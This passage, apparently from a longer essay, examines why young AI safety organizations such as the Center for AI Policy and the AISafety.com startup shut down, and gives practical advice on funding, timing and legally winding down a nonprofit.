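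One reader thought the center might be the best use of additional donations but worried that it would close anyway, making the gift useless. After sleeping on it, the reader gave $10,000, enough to run the center for about two days. The center needed more than 50 gifts of that size to last from June through September. Another commenter was wary of giving to a group that every major funder had already examined and refused. A platform that collects pledges only if they reach a minimum can address only the first reader's worry.

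The center stopped operating in June. Green-Lowe had insisted that poor budgeting did not cause the deficit, since the team's size looked modest in 2024 and income then fell by more than half. This seems only partly right. Each employee cost an average of about $160,000 a year. If the center had stayed at six people from January, it would have had roughly $363,000 left at the start of May, enough to last until mid-September, about when it hoped to hear from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

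Green-Lowe would reply that six people couldn't do the job. Congressional offices asked which part of the public the center represented and what other groups thought of its bill, and it lost credibility when nobody on staff had time to find out. Most of the 406 meetings took place in its second year, when the team was larger. But the center finished hiring that team with no guaranteed income for 2025, after the Long-Term Future Fund had already turned it down once, in March 2024.

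### Three explanations

In September 2025, Williams gave three explanations for the center's lack of money: its own failings, a very high bar for advocacy, and a funding system that favors research.

Several people told Williams that the most serious failing was hiring too quickly. Some employees ended up in jobs that didn't suit them, the center lacked technical expertise, and a restructuring solved only part of the problem. Staff disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two founding members left early. One said they had become more pessimistic about passing major laws within a few years, were not excited about the team, and did not find advocacy a good fit.

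Green-Lowe later said that a cofounder, Thomas Larsen, had left in spring 2024 for similar reasons, thinking the center was too weak to succeed before companies built superintelligence. Green-Lowe agreed that the center would most likely fail, but thought the stakes justified trying. He came to believe that funders had given Larsen's departure far too much weight.

Other advocacy groups started in the same period and have not publicly struggled for money, which suggests the cause was specific to the center. People familiar with the funding world also told Williams that the center's own shortcomings were the main cause, and this changed his view. Their opinion should carry somewhat less weight, because people close to funders may find it easier to fault a grantee than the funders.

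The second explanation is that funders expect more of advocates than of researchers. When Williams began writing, he believed most funders opposed advocacy, but by the end he thought most would fund it if it was excellent. The funders worried that a weak group would use up staffers' limited attention, make AI safety a partisan issue, or help pass a bad law that Congress would never repeal. Williams replied that one congressman who visited the center's student demonstrations had since attended other AI safety events, and that the center had worked to build relationships with both parties. He also thought a bill could include an expiry date.

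The best evidence on this point is Coefficient Giving's rejection email, which Green-Lowe published. The funder praised the center's policy thinking and found the center's lobbying record better than it had first believed. But it had an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups, because donations to them are scarce and get worse tax treatment, and it still had doubts about the center's political aptitude. The email supports both of the first two explanations. Longview wrote that the center was doing good work but that Longview knew of more promising projects than its donors could fund.

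In *lukeprog's quick takes*, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker described public argument as a small part of the work needed for concrete progress, perhaps necessary but "far from sufficient". This view would count only partly against the center, which put most of its effort into private meetings.

The third explanation rests on counts of money and people. Williams estimated that about 2.5% of AI safety funding, or $20 million a year, goes to direct advocacy, but the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%. At 2.5%, the center's budget would have been 8% of all direct advocacy funding. He also estimated very roughly that 38% of American donations come through foundations, donor-advised funds and company matching, which often can't give to a 501(c)(4). This part of the problem comes from tax law, not from the views of AI safety funders.

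Green-Lowe also counted grantmaking staff at five large funders, relying mostly on their public profiles. He found the equivalent of 19 people with a research background and five with experience in political advocacy, after splitting several hard-to-classify people evenly between the two groups. Counting all of those people as political experts would lower the ratio of researchers to advocates from almost four to one to about two to one, and counting them all as researchers would raise it to nearly nine to one. This imbalance could easily make funders slower to see the value of a meeting with a committee lawyer, though the census can't show that it changed any decision.

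A general bias toward research also cannot explain why the center closed while its rivals did not. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group in Washington, received large grants from Coefficient Giving for both its charity and its lobbying arm. A donor guide, *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, repeats Williams's judgment that the group was less short of money than others.

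Funders already had a high bar and few political experts in 2024, so neither can explain why the center's income halved in a year. Other things did change. Green-Lowe himself thought the center's reputation had fallen from good to lukewarm. Coefficient Giving's email mentioned several newer groups doing great work. Some donors told him that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, and Republicans had just taken control of the White House and the Senate. A commenter who works in government relations also pointed to press stories linking advocacy groups to their wealthy backers.

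Most likely, the center's early staffing problems hurt its reputation just as competition for a small pool of money increased. Because donors were generally reluctant to fund advocacy, few others were available when the first ones left. Some commenters suspected instead that funders with money in AI companies avoid groups that might slow those companies down. But Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had supported the center, which is evidence against a strong version of this claim.

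### How funders answered

Green-Lowe followed his appeal with a series of posts arguing that the field needed more advocates, political experts on grantmaking staff and written scoring criteria. He showed the last two posts to the five funders a week before publication. They corrected factual errors, but he said none of them answered his main points.

Some grantmakers defended how they work. One feared that advocates would chase any published target, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings. A Long-Term Future Fund manager doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria. Green-Lowe responded with scoring sheets from several foundations and with his own experience of judging applications for homelessness services, where applicants could largely work out their own scores in advance. He thought a funder could add a score for the quality of meetings and still overrule the total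 if it wrote down why.

The manager from the Long-Term Future Fund also told Green-Lowe directly that the center seemed to be confusing the ordinary unreliability of AI with the danger of AI killing everyone, and that it might give up honesty to gain influence. Green-Lowe pointed to three recent articles in which the center had warned openly of extinction, and got no reply on that point.

Several of the eight refusals may have had the same origin. One person who recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted to deferring mainly to what people in Washington said, and other funders may have asked the same few people.

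The commenter who was wary of donating explained why funders rarely say more. Funders gain little from criticizing an applicant in public, their advisers often want to stay anonymous, and their staff are short of time. Coefficient Giving later extended the deadline for a round of grantmaking jobs because too few people had applied, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

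Funders' silence still does harm. Green-Lowe wrote that if he had known in 2023 what donors expected, he might have turned the work down or aimed it differently. A founder who doesn't know what funders think could ask a board member to call ten people who deal with the group and report their views without naming them. The center might have learned about its reputation that way in 2024. Williams also thought the center should have talked more with effective altruists and rationalists, which might have revealed their doubts while there was still time to respond.

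### The AISafety.com startup

Elverlin's *Retrospective* describes a company he started with three colleagues in late 2021. They planned to use GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to automate office work for businesses in exchange for data about where the model failed.

They were looking for cases where a language model would follow a procedure despite a good reason to break it. For example, a customer might ask whether a product can arrive by a certain date. Under the standard procedure the answer is narrowly no, but the order would be so profitable that a sensible employee would make an exception. GPT-3 kept following the procedure. Elverlin suspected that language models in general couldn't reason strategically, which would have affected estimates of when they might become dangerous.

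He put in about $55,000 of his own money and took no salary, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave $50,000. He didn't want to speed up AI development, so he kept the company as quiet as he could, which made investors and customers harder to find. In November 2021 he gave the company a 20% chance of success.

In spring 2022 a personal contact brought in a large company, which paid only $1,300 a month for a first project that checked Word documents. The project produced none of the data Elverlin wanted, but he hoped it would lead to a larger one to sort incoming emails and pass tasks to the right people. Meanwhile, two of his three cofounders left, one because the contract had made his role unnecessary and the other to do a doctorate.

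The customer's own automation department then began a competing project. The intended users liked Elverlin's software, but the manager who had to approve the purchase stalled for a month, and Elverlin concluded that the customer would choose its own version. Microsoft was also preparing to add language models to Office. Experiments with GPT-4 suggested that the failures he was studying came from GPT-3's limited ability rather than a deeper inability to reason strategically. He stopped in April 2023, after 18 months.

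Elverlin summed up the causes as rapid progress in language models and the inherent challenges of startups. Rapid progress explains the threat from Microsoft and the loss of the research question, but not the loss of the customer, whose internal project was already under way. His longer account also includes causes he could have changed. He did too much of the work himself, depended on a single customer and kept the company quiet. He also thought finding customers was probably his weak point.

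A commenter suggested that Elverlin could have done the customer's task by hand at first, to learn whether anyone would buy the service before he built it. Elverlin replied that speed was a large part of what he was selling, but that the customer would probably have accepted a slow start. He agreed that the company might then have failed sooner, and considered that highly desirable.

The team also didn't need a company to study its research question. It could have written several dozen cases like the late delivery and run them on the smaller and larger versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI already sold. If the larger versions did better, the failures would probably disappear in later models. This test wouldn't have been conclusive, but it would have taken only weeks. Still, Elverlin had told his funder that the company had a 60% chance of failing, so its failure alone isn't evidence of a bad decision.

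### Closures and wind-downs since 2021

The table lists young organizations that closed, went dormant or merged, with the reasons people gave. It includes one funder, the FTX Future Fund.

| Organization | Started | Ended | Stated reason | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine | 2022 | 2022, after one cohort | No participant met its target, and other training programs were growing | Shimi |
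| FTX Future Fund | February 2022 | November 2022 | FTX, which paid for it, collapsed | Its staff, in a letter of resignation |
| AISafety.com startup | Late 2021 | April 2023 | Progress in language models and ordinary startup difficulties | Elverlin |
| Center for AI Policy | June 2023 | June 2025 | Funders declined to support it, for the three reasons above | Green-Lowe and Williams |
| Coordinal Research | Early 2025 | Spring 2026, dormant | No funding for the next stage, and larger companies had built similar tools | Mehta |
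| Conjecture | March 2022 | Its chief executive announced in March 2026 that it was drawing to a close | It ended after a product pivot, but the cause is unclear | Leahy, in a second-hand summary |
| Timaeus | 2023 | June 2026 | It merged into Resolution | Manifund |

Because groups that close quietly are missing, the table can't show how often young organizations close or which cause is most common.

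"We ran out of money" doesn't explain why nobody gave more. With another year of funding, the Center for AI Policy would have continued. Coordinal probably would have too, although Mehta's competitors would have kept improving. Refine would have stopped anyway because Shimi had come to doubt its aim, and Elverlin had lost his reason to continue. Lack of money therefore explains the first two closures much better than the others.

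Public explanations of a closure usually leave out quarrels. Williams wrote that he was not the right person to describe the disagreements among the center's staff, and Mehta chose not to explain two splits with cofounders. This is decent toward former colleagues, but it probably makes public accounts understate how often personal conflict contributes to a closure. They leave out private doubts about a leader's competence for the same reason, unless the leader admits them, as Elverlin did.

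The people who write these accounts also have interests that could bias them. Green-Lowe was still trying to raise money and hoped to restart the center when he described its record. Williams wanted donors to support more advocacy. He had also taken little part in the center's fundraising, so his view of the refusals was partly second-hand. Founders may want to raise money from the same few people again, which discourages them from blaming a funder by name. Unusually, Green-Lowe published the rejection emails, which are more useful than later recollections because the funders wrote them before the center closed.

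### How to wind down

An orderly closure takes several months and costs money, so founders have to choose the date while they still have funds. The runway formula already subtracts the closing reserve, so on the day runway reaches zero, the reserve is still in the bank, but that is the last day to give notice.

When the Center for AI Policy appealed to the public, it could no longer afford to give all its staff two months' notice. Salaries and health insurance made up about 93% of its spending, or $124,000 a month, so the notice would have cost $248,000, and it had $150,000. It would have had to decide to close about a month earlier, when it probably had around $283,000. The public appeal would have had to come even earlier, perhaps in January, to give donors time to investigate.

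The board should record the date and what would cancel it, such as a signed grant agreement that covers another six months. A funder's encouraging phone call should not count. The schedule for an American nonprofit with about ten staff might look like this.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Three months before the decision date | Tell staff and funders the date, and make any public appeal |
| Decision date | The board votes, and all staff hear the same day |
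| The next two weeks | Write to donors about restricted money, and give notice on the lease and subscriptions |
| Two months later | Pay final salaries and unused leave, and hand over documents |
| Months three and four | Pay remaining debts, pass on what is left, and file for dissolution with the state |
| Within about five months of dissolution | File the final tax return |

Founders often hesitate to warn staff early because some will leave. The Center for AI Policy's staff looked for other jobs during the fundraising appeal, with Green-Lowe's encouragement, and he accepted that he would have to replace some of them even if the appeal succeeded. Early warning helps staff prepare for losing more than a salary. In the United States, a foreign employee on an H-1B visa usually has at most 60 days to find another sponsor after the job ends. Employees generally can't extend their health insurance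 if the employer has ended its plan altogether.

Salaries and payroll taxes should come before other bills, partly because American tax authorities can pursue the responsible managers personally for tax withheld from staff. The group also needs to keep one person on after the others leave. The center planned to spend its last cash on accumulated leave, unforeseen expenses and an operations manager to carry out the shutdown.

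A group can't spend restricted money on closing costs without the donor's permission. Suppose it has $180,000 left, including $60,000 for a workshop it will no longer hold. Closing will cost $130,000, so it is $10,000 short. The founders should tell the donor about the shortfall and ask for a written reply that lets them spend $10,000 of the workshop money on severance, tells them to return the money, or lets them pass it to another group that will hold the workshop. They should also read their other grant agreements, because some funders want unspent money back. Whatever a 501(c)(3) still has after paying its debts must go to another charitable purpose, not to its founders.

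The people who closed these two organizations handled documents well. Williams compiled the center's internal papers for anyone who wants to start a successor, and offered to put them in touch with former staff. Elverlin published his company's code. Contacts are harder to pass on. A successor would need introductions to the congressional staffers the center knew, ideally before the center's lobbyists move to other jobs. Before handing anything over, someone should remove private notes about those staffers and delete job applications that the organization no longer has a legal reason to keep.

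Legal dissolution is the step founders most often skip. Green-Lowe kept the center's corporation and website, Mehta left Coordinal dormant, and Elverlin expected his company to change into something else. Keeping the entity lets founders restart without a new application, but they still have to file annual returns and pay state fees. Dissolving the group is usually better if nobody has restarted it within a year. A project with a fiscal sponsor has no entity to dissolve and can ask the sponsor to handle most of the schedule.

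Founders should publish their account last, once former staff have new jobs, but they should start collecting material for it on the day they decide to close. The most useful material is the odds of success they gave themselves at the start, the budget, the dates of promises and refusals, and the results that changed their minds. They should ask people who disagree with them to read a draft. Williams did, and his readers persuaded him that the center's own mistakes had mattered more than he had thought. Founders who leave out a conflict to protect former colleagues can at least tell readers that there was one, as Williams did.
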